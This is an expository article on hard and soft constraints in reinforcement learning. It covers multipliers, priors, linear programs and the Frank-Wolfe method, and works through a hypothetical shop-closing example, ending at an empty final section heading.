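# Hard and soft constraints in reinforcement learning: linear programs, Lagrange multipliers and compliance during training

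## What makes a constraint hard or soft

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its designers want it to collect as much reward as possible over time, but they often also want it to follow rules, called constraints. For example, a heating controller should save energy but still keep the rooms comfortable. A constraint is hard if every acceptable solution must satisfy it, and soft if a solution may violate it but incurs a penalty for doing so.

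The distinction between hard and soft constraints comes from mathematical optimisation, where a method searches for an answer and returns it at the end. A reinforcement learner acts while it is still searching, usually partly at random, so "the solution satisfies the constraint" can mean several things, and authors differ in what they call hard or soft.

### States, actions and scores

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process, which has states $s$, actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$ and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) describe the aim as learning from noisy experience,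 without a precise model of the process, a behaviour whose expected total reward is close to the maximum.

The agent's behaviour is its policy $\pi$, where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted total of rewards from state $s$ onwards. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total when the agent takes $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better $a$ is than the policy's average choice in that state.

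Many learners store a number for each action in each state, the score $\psi(s,a)$, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\psi(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\psi(s,b)}}$$

Only the differences between scores matter here, because adding the same amount to every score in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. Every finite score gives a probability above zero, so a low score makes an action rare but never rules it out. The proofs in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) rely on the probabilities being above zero.

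Learning then consists of changing the scores. Policy gradient methods move them in the direction in which expected reward rises, and for a softmax policy Mei and colleagues give that direction as

$$\frac{\partial V^\pi}{\partial \psi(s,a)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d^\pi(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A^\pi(s,a)$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value averaged over starting states and $d^\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state $s$. The score of an action rises if the action is better than the policy's average and falls if it is worse. It moves faster in states that the agent visits often and for actions that it takes often. In practice the agent estimates all this from samples. After taking an action that turned out well, it raises that action's score in proportion to $1-\pi(a\mid s)$ and lowers the scores of the alternatives in proportion to their own probabilities.

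Because of the factor $\pi(a\mid s)$, an action with a tiny probability gets a tiny update to its score, however good the action is. Chi and colleagues cite a result that softmax policy gradient can need exponentially many iterations or worse, and they trace the slowness to cases where the best action has a probability close to zero. Suppose people give the agent a guideline, a rule stated in advance of the form "in states like this, do not do that", and implement it by setting the action's score very low. If the guideline is wrong, the low score also keeps the agent from getting the experience that would correct the mistake.

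### Costs, limits and multipliers

Designers can also keep a rule apart from the reward. They give the agent a second signal, a cost $c(s,a)$, which might be 1 whenever the agent does the unwanted thing and 0 otherwise. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected discounted total of rewards under a policy and $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected discounted total of costs. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with one or more such costs, each with a limit $d$. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the problem in its usual form:

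$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

Methods that deal with constraints often use linear programs. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function of some variables, subject to linear equalities and inequalities. The points that satisfy all of these form a region with flat sides, and if the region is bounded, at least one of its corners is optimal. A CMDP with few states can be written as a linear program whose variables are how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there.

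A Lagrange multiplier is a weight $\lambda\ge 0$ used to move a constraint into the objective. The learner then maximizes $J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)$, so each unit of cost above the limit $d$ lowers the objective by $\lambda$. Training usually alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$, which rises if the cost is above the limit and falls if it is below.

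Whether a multiplier makes a constraint hard or soft depends on how far one follows this procedure. The full problem is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[\,J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\,\big]$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, raising $\lambda$ lowers the bracket without bound, so that policy cannot be the maximum as long as some other policy meets the limit. For a policy that meets the limit, the smallest value of the bracket is $J_R(\pi)$, attained at $\lambda=0$. The problem is therefore the same as the CMDP when $\lambda$ is free to grow, and its solution must meet the limit. At any moment during training, however, $\lambda$ is finite and acts as an ordinary penalty, so a violation still improves the objective if it adds more reward than the penalty subtracts.

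### The same limit under both names

*Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020) takes its definitions from Boyd and Vandenberghe's optimisation textbook. A hard constraint consists of a function and a threshold that the function's value at the solution must respect. A soft constraint has the same two parts, but the solution may violate the threshold, in which case a penalty set by a specified rule is subtracted from the objective.

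They also explain why someone might want a soft constraint. A control system that uses more energy than planned is wasteful, but nothing breaks. A product manager may ask for a better result on one metric while another drops by no more than about X per cent, where X is a guess that may turn out to be unattainable. If no policy can meet the limit, a hard constraint leaves the problem without a solution, while a soft one still allows a trade-off.

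These definitions are sufficient in optimisation, but in reinforcement learning a limit on expected total cost is called both hard and soft. Calian and colleagues compare their own method with two baselines. They label the one that learns the multiplier $\lambda$ during training "hard" and the one that keeps $\lambda$ fixed "soft". Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) also use a learned multiplier in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, but they describe the multiplier as relaxing a hard constraint into a soft one, because a violation now acts as a penalty.

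*Reduced Policy Optimization for Continuous Control with Hard Constraints* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) classifies every method that limits expected total cost as soft. These include multiplier methods and constrained policy optimisation, a well-known algorithm that tries to keep each policy update within the limit. The paper defines a hard constraint as an explicit condition on the action that the agent must strictly satisfy at every step.

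Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count constrained reinforcement learning as soft because the agent can try any action while it learns. They use the term "hard guarantees" only where the agent stays safe both during and after training. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, distinguish three levels of safety. At the highest level, the constraint holds at all times, and at the middle level it holds with a stated probability. At the lowest level, which includes penalties and limits on expected total cost, the method only encourages compliance. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) instead describes a continuum, with multiplier methods towards the soft end.

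These definitions are mathematically compatible. Calian and colleagues classify the condition on the final solution, Bohez and colleagues the mechanism inside the algorithm, Ding and colleagues the single step, and Krasowski and colleagues the behaviour during training. Readers go wrong when they assume that a guarantee under one definition also holds under another. A multiplier method that is "hard" by Calian and colleagues' definition gives none of the protection during training that an engineer would expect from Krasowski and colleagues' definition.

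The meaning of "hard" can shift within a single paper. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins with a hard formulation that applies to every step of every possible trajectory, and a soft one that subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. For the reinforcement learner, the hard formulation becomes a CMDP, which limits only an expected discounted sum. The paper notes this difference and adds that the multiplier then has much the same effect as the weight in the soft version. For the learner, the two versions therefore differ largely in whether an algorithm or a person sets the weight.

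### Three questions about any constraint

Asking what a constraint limits, how the method enforces it, and when it holds is more useful than labeling it hard or soft.

A constraint may limit a score, an action in a given state, or an expected total. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven common formulations. Some limit a sum over the whole episode (one run of the task from start to finish), such as the expected total cost or the expected number of visits to unsafe states. Another limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point. Others set a threshold for each step, either for the expected cost at that step or for the cost itself. Bohez and colleagues illustrate why these differences matter in practice with a walking robot that must reach a minimum average speed. The robot can lurch between fast and slow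 and still comply, although its users want a steady pace.

A method can enforce a constraint by restriction or by penalty. A restriction removes options, either by deleting an action from the list before the agent chooses or by limiting the search to policies that meet the condition. A penalty leaves every option open but makes some less attractive. If a forbidden action brings 3 units of extra reward and the penalty is 2, the agent learns to take it. If the penalty is 4, the agent learns to avoid the action, though a softmax policy will still take it occasionally. A learned multiplier is a penalty whose size changes during training. Designers can combine restrictions and penalties. Brunke and colleagues note that robots often have hard limits on their motor commands and soft limits on the states they may reach.

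The time at which a constraint holds is the easiest of the three to overlook. It may hold at every step, in every training episode, only on average, or only once training has converged. The average may be over the random outcomes of one policy or over the many policies the agent uses as it learns. Even a condition such as "the cost stays below the threshold at every step with probability 1" describes a single policy, so it covers training only if every policy used during training satisfies it. Multiplier methods generally do not guarantee this. In the experiments of Calian and colleagues, the learned multiplier starts at zero, so the agent initially receives no penalty for violations.

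The answers to the three questions can vary independently. For example, a method may consider only policies that meet a limit on an expected total. Even then, the agent may break the rule on any given day, because the limit applies to an average.

### One rule written three ways

One example of a constraint is the rule "do not close a shop that is open", applied to a hypothetical agent that manages ten shops during an epidemic. Each day, the agent decides for each open shop whether to close it.

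As a ban, the rule removes "close" from the agent's options for every open shop. As a limit, it allows at most one expected closure per week. As a score target, it might require that the score of "close" be no higher than −5 whenever a shop is open. Roy, Zhang and colleagues write guidelines as score targets in *Knowledge Infused Policy Gradients for Adaptive Pandemic Control* (2021), which combines hard and soft rules in one agent.

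| Version of the rule | What it limits | Usual enforcement | When it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score target | the score of "close" when a shop is open | a penalty on the score, or a restriction on each score update | once the update has brought the score to its target |
| Ban | the action "close" when a shop is open | restriction of the options | at every step, from the first day of training |
| Weekly limit | the expected number of closures | a penalty with a learned multiplier, or a linear program | on average over weeks, often only for the final policy |

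Suppose first that "leave open" has a score of 0 and "close" has a score of −5. The softmax gives "close" a probability of about 0.67 per cent for each shop on each day. With ten shops and seven days, the expected number of closures is at most 0.47 a week, so the agent meets both the score target and the weekly limit. It does not meet the ban, because if all ten shops are open on Monday, there is about a 37 per cent chance that at least one closes by Sunday.

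The score target does not guarantee even this. If the score of "leave open" also drifts down to −5, the target is still met, but the two scores are equal and the agent closes each open shop with probability one half every day. On the first day alone, it closes five shops on average. A target for one score does little to constrain behaviour unless something also keeps the other scores from drifting.

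An agent under the ban can miss the score target without closing anything. Suppose both scores start at 0 and the ban applies throughout training. The probability of "close" is then zero, so the policy gradient for its score is also zero and the score stays at 0, well above −5. If an operator lifts the ban after training, the agent closes open shops half the time, because it has learned nothing about the rule.

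The weekly limit allows much rougher behaviour. A policy could close all ten shops at once when infections jump, which happens in one week out of ten, and close none in the other weeks. The expected number of closures is exactly one per week, so the policy meets the limit, but it breaks the ban ten times in the bad week. It would also fail a stricter formulation from the survey by Wachi and colleagues, under which the total must stay within the limit with probability 1, not just in expectation. If a multiplier enforces the limit, the agent may have closed far more than one shop a week during training before it settled on this policy.

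The ban covers only the actions the agent chooses. Suppose the agent can also impose a curfew. It does so, customers stay away, and three owners close their shops in the same week. The agent has not violated the ban, because it never chose "close". But if the cost counts every closure, whatever the reason, and the same thing happens week after week, the agent has broken the weekly limit. To prevent such closures by restricting the agent's actions, the designers would have to check each action against the states it can lead to, as Krasowski and colleagues require, and they would need a model of how customers and owners respond.

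## Soft constraints that data can outweigh

A soft constraint can give the learner an initial estimate that experience may change. Bayesian statistics expresses such an estimate as a prior, a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, chosen before seeing the data. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data to produce an updated distribution, the posterior. The soft half of the method in *Knowledge Infused Policy Gradients for Adaptive Pandemic Control* works this way, with the score $\psi(s,a)$ as the unknown quantity. The hard half imposes the same kind of score target with a linear program.

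### A rule as a prior belief

Under the rule "do not close a shop that is open", the score of "close" has a negative target $\omega$. The prior is a Laplace distribution centred on the target:

$$p(\psi)=\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|\psi-\omega|/b}$$

This density has a sharp peak at $\omega$ and falls by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, with each additional distance $b$ from the peak. The paper uses $b=1$, so the logarithm of the density is $-|\psi-\omega|-\log 2$.

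The data are pairs of states and actions from runs in a simulator. The likelihood of one pair is the softmax probability $\pi$ of the action in it. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior and divides by a number that does not depend on the score, so in logarithms

$$\log p(\psi\mid\text{data})=\log\pi-|\psi-\omega|+\text{constant}$$

The learner changes the score in the direction that raises this quantity. As in ordinary policy gradients, the data contribute $I-\pi$ to the score of action $a$, where $I$ is 1 if the agent took $a$ and 0 otherwise. The derivative of $-|\psi-\omega|$ is $-1$ when the score is above the target and $+1$ when it is below, which is $-\text{sign}(\psi-\omega)$. The gradient is therefore

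$$(I-\pi)-\alpha\,\text{sign}(\psi-\omega)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a weight for the importance of the rule, equal to 1 in the plain derivation. Choosing a weight $\alpha$ is equivalent to choosing a prior of width $b=1/\alpha$, so a larger weight means a narrower prior. With several rules, the paper assumes they are independent and adds one such term for each.

The rule pushes the score towards $\omega$ equally hard at any distance, whereas a normal prior would push harder the further the score was from $\omega$. The push from the data shrinks as the policy matches the data better, so the score settles where the two pushes cancel. If the data's push is always weaker than the rule's, the score settles at $\omega$.

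### How much data it takes

A made-up example shows how much $\alpha$ matters. An agent chooses between "close" and "leave open" for one shop. The score of "leave open" stays at 0, and the rule sets $\omega=-1$ for "close". The agent learns from a fixed record in which closing was the right choice 90 per cent of the time, and every example in the record has an action value $Q$ of 1.

Without the rule, the agent would learn to close the shop with probability 90 per cent. With the rule, while the score is above −1, the average gradient is $0.9-\pi-\alpha$. For $\alpha=0.2$ this is zero at $\pi=0.7$, so the agent settles at 70 per cent. The data have moved it well above the 27 per cent that a score of −1 gives, but the rule still keeps it below 90 per cent.

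At a score of −1, the data push upwards with a force of $0.9-0.27$, or about 0.63. If $\alpha$ is larger than that, the rule outweighs the data just above the target, and just below it both push upwards. The score therefore stays at −1, and would stay there even if the record for closing were somewhat better.

| How the rule enters | Probability of closing |
|---|---|
| No rule | 90% |
| In every example, $\alpha=0.2$ | 70% |
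| In every example, $\alpha=0.5$ | 40% |
| In every example, $\alpha=1$ | 27% |
| Once per 100 examples, $\alpha=1$ | 89% |

The last row applies Bayes' rule in the standard way, counting the prior once however many examples there are. The total gradient over 100 examples is $100\,(0.9-\pi)-1$, which is zero when $\pi$ is 89 per cent. With ten examples the agent would settle at 80 per cent, and with a thousand at 89.9 per cent. The formula in the paper instead adds the prior's term to the gradient of each example, so the prior's weight grows in proportion to the number of examples.

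The paper's experiments use $\omega=-1$ and $\alpha=1$ for the rule against closing open shops. The data term $I-\pi$ always lies strictly between −1 and 1, so when $\alpha=1$ and the action values are positive, no example can push the score away from the target as hard as the rule pushes it towards the target. The paper calls the constraint soft because the agent learns it gradually, but according to the formula, more data would not overturn it. In practice, individual scores can still miss their targets because the agent fits functions that share features across states.

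It is also not entirely clear what $\omega=-1$ means. The derivation assumes that $\omega$ is a large positive or negative number, but it is described in the experiments as the strength of the constraint. If −1 only marks a direction and the real target lies far below, the score of "close" keeps falling past −1 at $\alpha=1$.

### Counting advice for and against

The method reduces to a simpler one when the targets are distant. *Knowledge-Based Probabilistic Logic Learning* (Odom, Khot and colleagues, 2015) lets people give advice as logical statements, which the learner takes into account at every update. The paper found that advice sped up learning on data about objects and their relations, where the errors were systematic. *Human-Guided Learning for Probabilistic Logic Models* (Odom and Natarajan, 2018) extended the approach to data in which some classes are much rarer than others.

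Roy, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Infused Policy Gradients with Upper Confidence Bound for Relational Bandits*, show how this advice relates to the Laplace prior. Suppose that every target is so far away that the score never reaches it. A rule in favour of the action then always contributes $+\alpha$ and a rule against it always contributes $-\alpha$. If $n_t$ rules favour the action and $n_f$ oppose it, the gradient becomes

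$$(I-\pi)+\alpha\,(n_t-n_f)$$

This is the number of pieces of advice for the action minus the number against it, which is how Odom and colleagues' method uses advice. The result requires equal weights, so one rule for and one against cancel, even if one comes from an epidemiologist and the other from a passer-by.

Counting also removes the floor that a nearby target provides, so enough soft rules on one side can act almost like a ban. In the shop example with $\alpha=0.2$, having two more rules against closing than for it lowers the probability of closing to 50 per cent. When the difference is five, the combined push is 1, which the data can never balance, and the probability falls towards zero.

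### The reward changes the strength of the rule

The gradient above is only one factor of the actual update. The pandemic method multiplies it by the action's probability and by the action value:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\,\big[(I-\pi)-\alpha\,\text{sign}(\psi-\omega)\big]\,Q(s,a)$$

The rule is inside the brackets, so the reward scales it too. If $Q$ is zero, the rule has no effect. If $Q$ is negative, as it would be with a reward of minus the number of infections, the rule moves the score away from the rule's target. Adding the same positive amount to every $Q$ makes the rule stronger, even though it doesn't change how $Q$ ranks the actions. A designer who tunes $\alpha$ and later adds a constant to the reward therefore also changes the rule's strength.

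Roy and colleagues encountered the problem of zero rewards in their work on contextual bandits, tasks in which the learner makes one choice at a time in a given context, such as which song to recommend, and the choice does not affect what comes next. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so failures would produce no update. To prevent this, they add 1 to the reward. A rule then still has an effect after a failure, half as strong as after a success.

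The change has a side effect in their pseudocode, which updates only the option the learner has just picked. For that option $I=1$, and the gradient before scaling is $1-\pi+1$, which is always positive, if the expert favours it, and $1-\pi-1$, which is always negative, if the expert does not. The advice alone determines whether the score rises or falls, and the reward affects only by how much. The learner can still come to favour one recommended song over another, because successes raise a score faster than failures do, but data cannot reverse the expert's judgement of a song.

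Advice can be wrong, especially early on, when the expert has seen little of the user. The same paper therefore adds a confidence term to the gradient:

$$-\frac{\log|\pi_k-\pi^*|}{2k}$$

Here $k$ counts the choices so far, $\pi_k$ is the probability of the option picked, and $\pi^*$ is its probability under the best policy. The algorithm uses its current best guess in place of $\pi^*$. The term shrinks as $k$ grows, and Roy and colleagues intend it to temper the advice until the expert knows more. However, the bound behind the term limits the squared error, so the term is missing a square root and shrinks faster than the bound justifies.

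As written, though, the term is positive whatever the advice is, so it acts as a bonus for whatever the learner tries. With a gap of 0.5, the bonus is about 0.35 at the first choice, which weakens advice against an option from −1 to −0.65 but strengthens advice in favour from 1 to 1.35. By the fiftieth choice, it is below 0.01.

The experiments fit the intended purpose. In a simulated music service, Roy and colleagues measured regret, the reward lost compared with always making the right choice. With perfect advice, the version without the confidence term had the lowest regret for most of the run, and a method that used no advice had the highest. When the advice was right only 60 per cent of the time over the first 50 choices, the version with the confidence term did best. On real data, advice helped most with films, where experts found it easy to give. On a sports dataset with noisy advice,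 the method without advice did best at first.

### Tuning the weight of a penalty

All these schemes need someone to choose $\alpha$, and penalties on a total cost pose the same problem. Calian and colleagues let the data help choose the weight. Their method, MetaL, starts from a multiplier $\lambda$ that rises while the cost $J_C$ is above its limit $d$, and makes the size of each step adjustable:

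$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha_1e^{\eta}\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

Here $\alpha_1$ is a fixed learning rate and $\eta$ is adjustable. After each agent update, the method measures the error of the agent's value estimates on a separate batch of experience. It then computes the derivative of that error with respect to $\eta$, which shows how a slightly different $\eta$ would have changed the error, and moves $\eta$ in the direction that reduces it. This derivative is called a meta-gradient because it is calculated through the agent's update.

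Calian and colleagues tested MetaL on four simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to walking with a humanoid body. Some of the limits were impossible to meet. The researchers ranked the methods by return minus 1,000 times the overshoot, the average amount by which the cost exceeded its limit.

| Method | Return | Overshoot | Return after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
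| Fixed $\lambda=0.1$ | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |
| Fixed $\lambda=1$ | 684 | 0.17 | 512 |
| Fixed $\lambda=100$ | 315 | 0.20 | 119 |
| Learned $\lambda$, ordinary steps | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |

MetaL keeps almost all of the unconstrained agent's return and halves the overshoot. The ordinary learned multiplier violates the constraint less than MetaL does, and would rank above it if each unit of overshoot had a weight of about 3,700 instead of 1,000. Ranking MetaL first therefore makes more sense when overshoot means wasted energy than when it means injuries. A fixed weight of 0.1 comes close on average, but it failed completely on the humanoid task in one setting where the limit could be met. The largest penalty eliminated most of the return without improving compliance.

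The two learned multipliers differ most clearly when no policy can meet the limit. On the pole task, the ordinary multiplier drove the agent to reduce violations, sacrificing nearly everything else. Under MetaL, the step size shrank towards zero, $\lambda$ settled at a finite value, and the agent optimised its return under that fixed penalty. Because $\eta$ responds to errors in value estimates rather than to the quality of this compromise, the evidence that the compromise works well comes from experiments.

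### Learning the constraint from demonstrations

Sometimes people follow an unwritten rule, and the constraint has to be inferred from data. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) assume that the reward is known and look for a cost function that explains why experts did not collect more of it. Their constraint is soft in that it holds on average.

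The method alternates between two steps. It first trains a policy to maximise the reward while keeping the expected total cost, under the current cost function, below a limit. It then changes the cost function to make the cost of the policies found so far as high as possible while keeping the experts' cost within the limit. For instance, if the agent gets more reward than the experts by driving very close to the car in front, close driving is given a high cost and the next policy has to avoid it. Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version ends with the experts' behaviour, provided that only one policy achieves the experts' reward. The practical version raises the average cost of all earlier policies, which is easier to compute but loses the guarantee.

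On four small synthetic tasks, the mean squared error between the true and learned constraints was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for an earlier method that learns hard constraints. The newer method learns one constraint at a time and assumes that the demonstrations show good behaviour. Gaurav and colleagues expect that poor demonstrations would lead it to a different constraint, under which the poor behaviour is optimal. For example, if the drivers in the data routinely speed, the learned constraint would allow speeding.

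In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) learn penalties instead of a limit on an average. They assume that the probability of a demonstrator choosing a path grows exponentially with the path's reward, including penalties. The learner raises the penalty on a feature, such as stepping on a blue square, when its current model predicts that feature more often than it appears in the demonstrations.

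Glazier and colleagues tested their method on grids where a straight step reduces the reward by 4 and breaking a constraint reduces it by 50. With these penalties, an agent walks around a forbidden square if the detour takes up to twelve extra steps, and otherwise crosses it. With 100 demonstrations, the method almost never reported a penalty where there was none. It cannot find rules about places that no demonstrator had reason to visit, so the researchers did not count missed constraints. The penalties are attached to features such as colour, so they carry over to a new grid. Agents that started with penalties from an earlier grid learned faster and collected more reward than agents that started without them.

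### Clinical guidelines as a reward for reasoning

Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, apply soft guidelines to language models that answer questions about patients. In their method, GUIDER, the model writes out a chain of clinical conditions and actions before it gives its answer. The reward is

$$R=R_{\text{ans}}\,(1+0.2\,R_{\text{proc}})$$

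where $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{proc}}$ measures how well the chain agrees with clinical guidelines. Two valid guidelines can reach the same decision by different routes, so GUIDER compares the chain with four candidate chains. The same model generates these under a different prompt, after training on annotated guideline paths. A candidate counts for more if it covers more of the annotated path.

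As in the pandemic method, a multiplication removes the guideline's effect when the main reward is zero. Here this is deliberate, because a model can follow a guideline faithfully and still give the wrong answer for the patient. The weight of 0.2 does not always limit the guideline's influence, because GUIDER samples four attempts per case, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. If all four answers are correct, the attempts differ only in how well they follow the guidelines, and the division cancels the factor of 0.2, so the guideline affects the update at full strength. If all four are wrong, the guideline has no effect through the reward, although training on the annotated paths continues.

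Results from a 14-billion-parameter model on MedGUIDE, a cancer benchmark, show why the combination matters. Training on answers alone gave an accuracy of 80.1 and a guideline adherence of 54.5. Adding the single annotated path for each case raised adherence to 71.6 but lowered accuracy to 68.2. GUIDER reached 82.5 in accuracy and 73.5 in adherence. It beat the best rival clinical method on accuracy by 3.3 points, and a different method, the best rival on adherence, by 3.1. On RealMedQA, a set of realistic clinical questions, GUIDER scored 1.9 out of 5, while the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.8.

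Another language model assigned several of these scores, and clinicians have not yet assessed whether the advice is safe. The process reward measures agreement between two chains by the share of words they have in common. Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that it can miss clinically equivalent steps that are worded differently, so a model may lose reward for following the guideline in different words.

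## Hard guidelines imposed by a linear program at each update

Data can outweigh a soft guideline, so *Knowledge Infused Policy Gradients for Adaptive Pandemic Control* offers a hard version for rules that the data should not outweigh. At each update, a linear program sets the score of an action to a target $\omega$ wherever a guideline applies, and the agent moves its scores part of the way towards the program's solution. The procedure comes from the conditional gradient method, an optimisation technique whose guarantees depend on conditions that the pandemic version does not fully meet.

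### The conditional gradient method

Suppose the task is to minimise a smooth function $f(x)$, such as a prediction error, over a set of allowed points. An ordinary gradient step moves downhill and may leave the set. One remedy is to return to the nearest allowed point after each step, but finding that point can take a lot of computation. The conditional gradient method, also known as the Frank-Wolfe algorithm after the two mathematicians who published it in 1956, never leaves the set if it starts inside it. It repeats three operations:

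1. Compute the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ at the current point.
2. Find the allowed point $s$ that minimises the linear function $\langle s,\nabla f(x)\rangle$, the sum of the products of the coordinates of $s$ and the gradient.
3. Replace $x$ with $(1-\gamma)\,x+\gamma s$, where the step size $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. (In this section $\gamma$ is a step size, not the discount factor.)

If linear equalities and inequalities define the allowed set, the second operation is a linear program. The method requires the set to be convex, which means it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The new point lies on the segment between two allowed points, so it is allowed too. The set must also be bounded, because otherwise the linear function may have no minimum.

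For example, take $f(x)=(x-1)^2$ with $x$ between −2 and 2, and start at −2. The function is decreasing there, so the solution to the linear problem is the right-hand end, 2. A step size of 2/3 moves $x$ to 0.67, and a step size of 1/2 then moves it past the minimum to 1.33. The solution to the linear problem is now −2, and a step size of 2/5 moves $x$ back to 0. Because every step is towards an end of the interval rather than the minimum at 1, the method can settle at the minimum only if the step size $\gamma$ shrinks.

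### Boosting under a fixed bound

The pandemic paper cites Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Functional Frank-Wolfe Boosting for General Loss Functions*, for its version of the method. Boosting builds a predictor $F$ by adding simple functions $h_j$ one at a time, each with a weight $\alpha_j$. If it adds too many, the predictor can start to fit the noise in the training data and do worse on new data. Wang and colleagues prevent this by limiting the total weight to a constant $C$:

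$$F(x)=\sum_j\alpha_j h_j(x),\qquad \sum_j|\alpha_j|\le C$$

They also require every simple function to take values between −1 and 1. Otherwise the limit on the weights would have no effect, because a learner could halve a weight and double its function without changing the prediction. Together, the two conditions keep every prediction between $-C$ and $C$.

In round $t$, the algorithm looks for the simple function that agrees best with the negative gradient of the loss, the direction in which the error falls. It multiplies this function by $C$ and mixes it into the predictor with $\gamma=2/(t+2)$, so all the old weights shrink by the factor $1-\gamma$ and the new function receives the weight $\gamma C$. If the old weights added up to at most $C$, the new ones add up to at most $(1-\gamma)C+\gamma C=C$. The limit therefore holds after every round.

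Wang and colleagues prove that the training error comes within a constant divided by $t+2$ of the lowest possible error under the limit. The proof assumes a convex loss with bounded curvature and an exact solution of the linear problem in each round. If the solutions are slightly inexact, the constant grows but the rate stays the same. The researchers tested the method on public datasets, averaging over 20 random splits into training and test halves. Running more rounds did not worsen its predictions, even on datasets where ordinary boosting began to overfit.

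### The guideline program

The pandemic agent also builds its score function in stages, adding a simple linear model at each update. In the hard version, each addition is followed by a linear program over the scores:

$$\min_\psi\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\psi(s,a)\,g(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\psi(s,a)=\omega_i\ \text{ wherever guideline } i \text{ applies}$$

Here $D$ is the set of state-action pairs from the agent's runs in the simulator, and $g(s,a)=\pi(s,a)\,[I-\pi(s,a)]\,Q(s,a)$ is the policy gradient without any soft rules. The program treats $g$ as a fixed list of numbers. If $\psi^*$ is its solution, the agent replaces its scores with

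$$(1-\gamma)\,\psi+\gamma\,\psi^*$$

The designers set $\gamma$ by experiment and reduce it as learning progresses.

When a score is under a guideline, the constraint fixes $\psi^*$ at $\omega$, so the mix becomes $\psi-\gamma(\psi-\omega)$. A gradient descent step of size $\gamma$ on the penalty $\tfrac12(\psi-\omega)^2$ gives the same result. The hard rule therefore pulls a score towards its target as a soft rule with a normal prior would, more strongly the further away the score is. Unlike the pull of the pandemic method's soft rules, this pull does not depend on $\pi$ or $Q$, so the hard rule works the same way whatever the rewards are.

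Two guidelines can also contradict each other. If one sets the score of "close" to +1 when hospitals are full and another sets it to −1 when a shop is open, both apply to an open shop in a city with full hospitals. The linear program then has no solution, because the score cannot equal both +1 and −1. Two soft rules of equal weight would instead roughly cancel while the score lies between the targets.

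The program mainly has to choose the free scores, those under no guideline, and here the printed formula has two gaps. The first is that it sets no bound on these scores. If the coefficient $g$ of a free score is 0.2, a score of −1,000 contributes −200 to the sum and a score of −1,000,000 contributes −200,000, so the sum has no minimum and the problem is unbounded. The boosting method avoids this with its constant $C$. If each free score could vary separately between $-C$ and $C$, the solution would put every one of them at one end or the other, depending on the sign of $g$. That wouldn't require a solver, although one would be useful if the scores shared features and could not vary separately.

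The formula's other problem is that it minimises the sum. Since $g$ points towards higher reward, the agent should maximise it. With a bound in place, a good action with a positive $g$ would get the target $-C$, and mixing in this target would make the agent less likely to choose that action. In boosting, minimisation is correct when the coefficients are the gradient of a loss. Wang and colleagues' main algorithm uses the negative gradient and maximises, which is equivalent. The pandemic formula combines the two conventions, minimising as in boosting but using an upward gradient as in Wang and colleagues' algorithm. The agents in the paper's experiments did learn, so the code probably differs from the formula on both points.

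| | Boosting under a bound | Guideline program as printed |
|---|---|---|
| What the constraint limits | total weight of the simple functions | scores of actions under a guideline |
| Bound on the free variables | $C$ | none stated |
| Linear problem | maximises agreement with the direction of falling loss | minimises agreement with the direction of rising reward |
| Where the gradient enters | in the linear problem only | in an ordinary update and again in the linear problem |
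| Step size | $2/(t+2)$ | set by experiment, decaying |
| Guarantee | error approaches the optimum at a known rate, for convex losses | none stated |

Fixing both gaps would not restore the guarantee in the last row, because the proof for boosting requires a convex loss. With two actions, the expected reward follows an S-shaped curve as one score rises. The loss is the negative of that reward, and it is not convex.

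### How much of the gap remains

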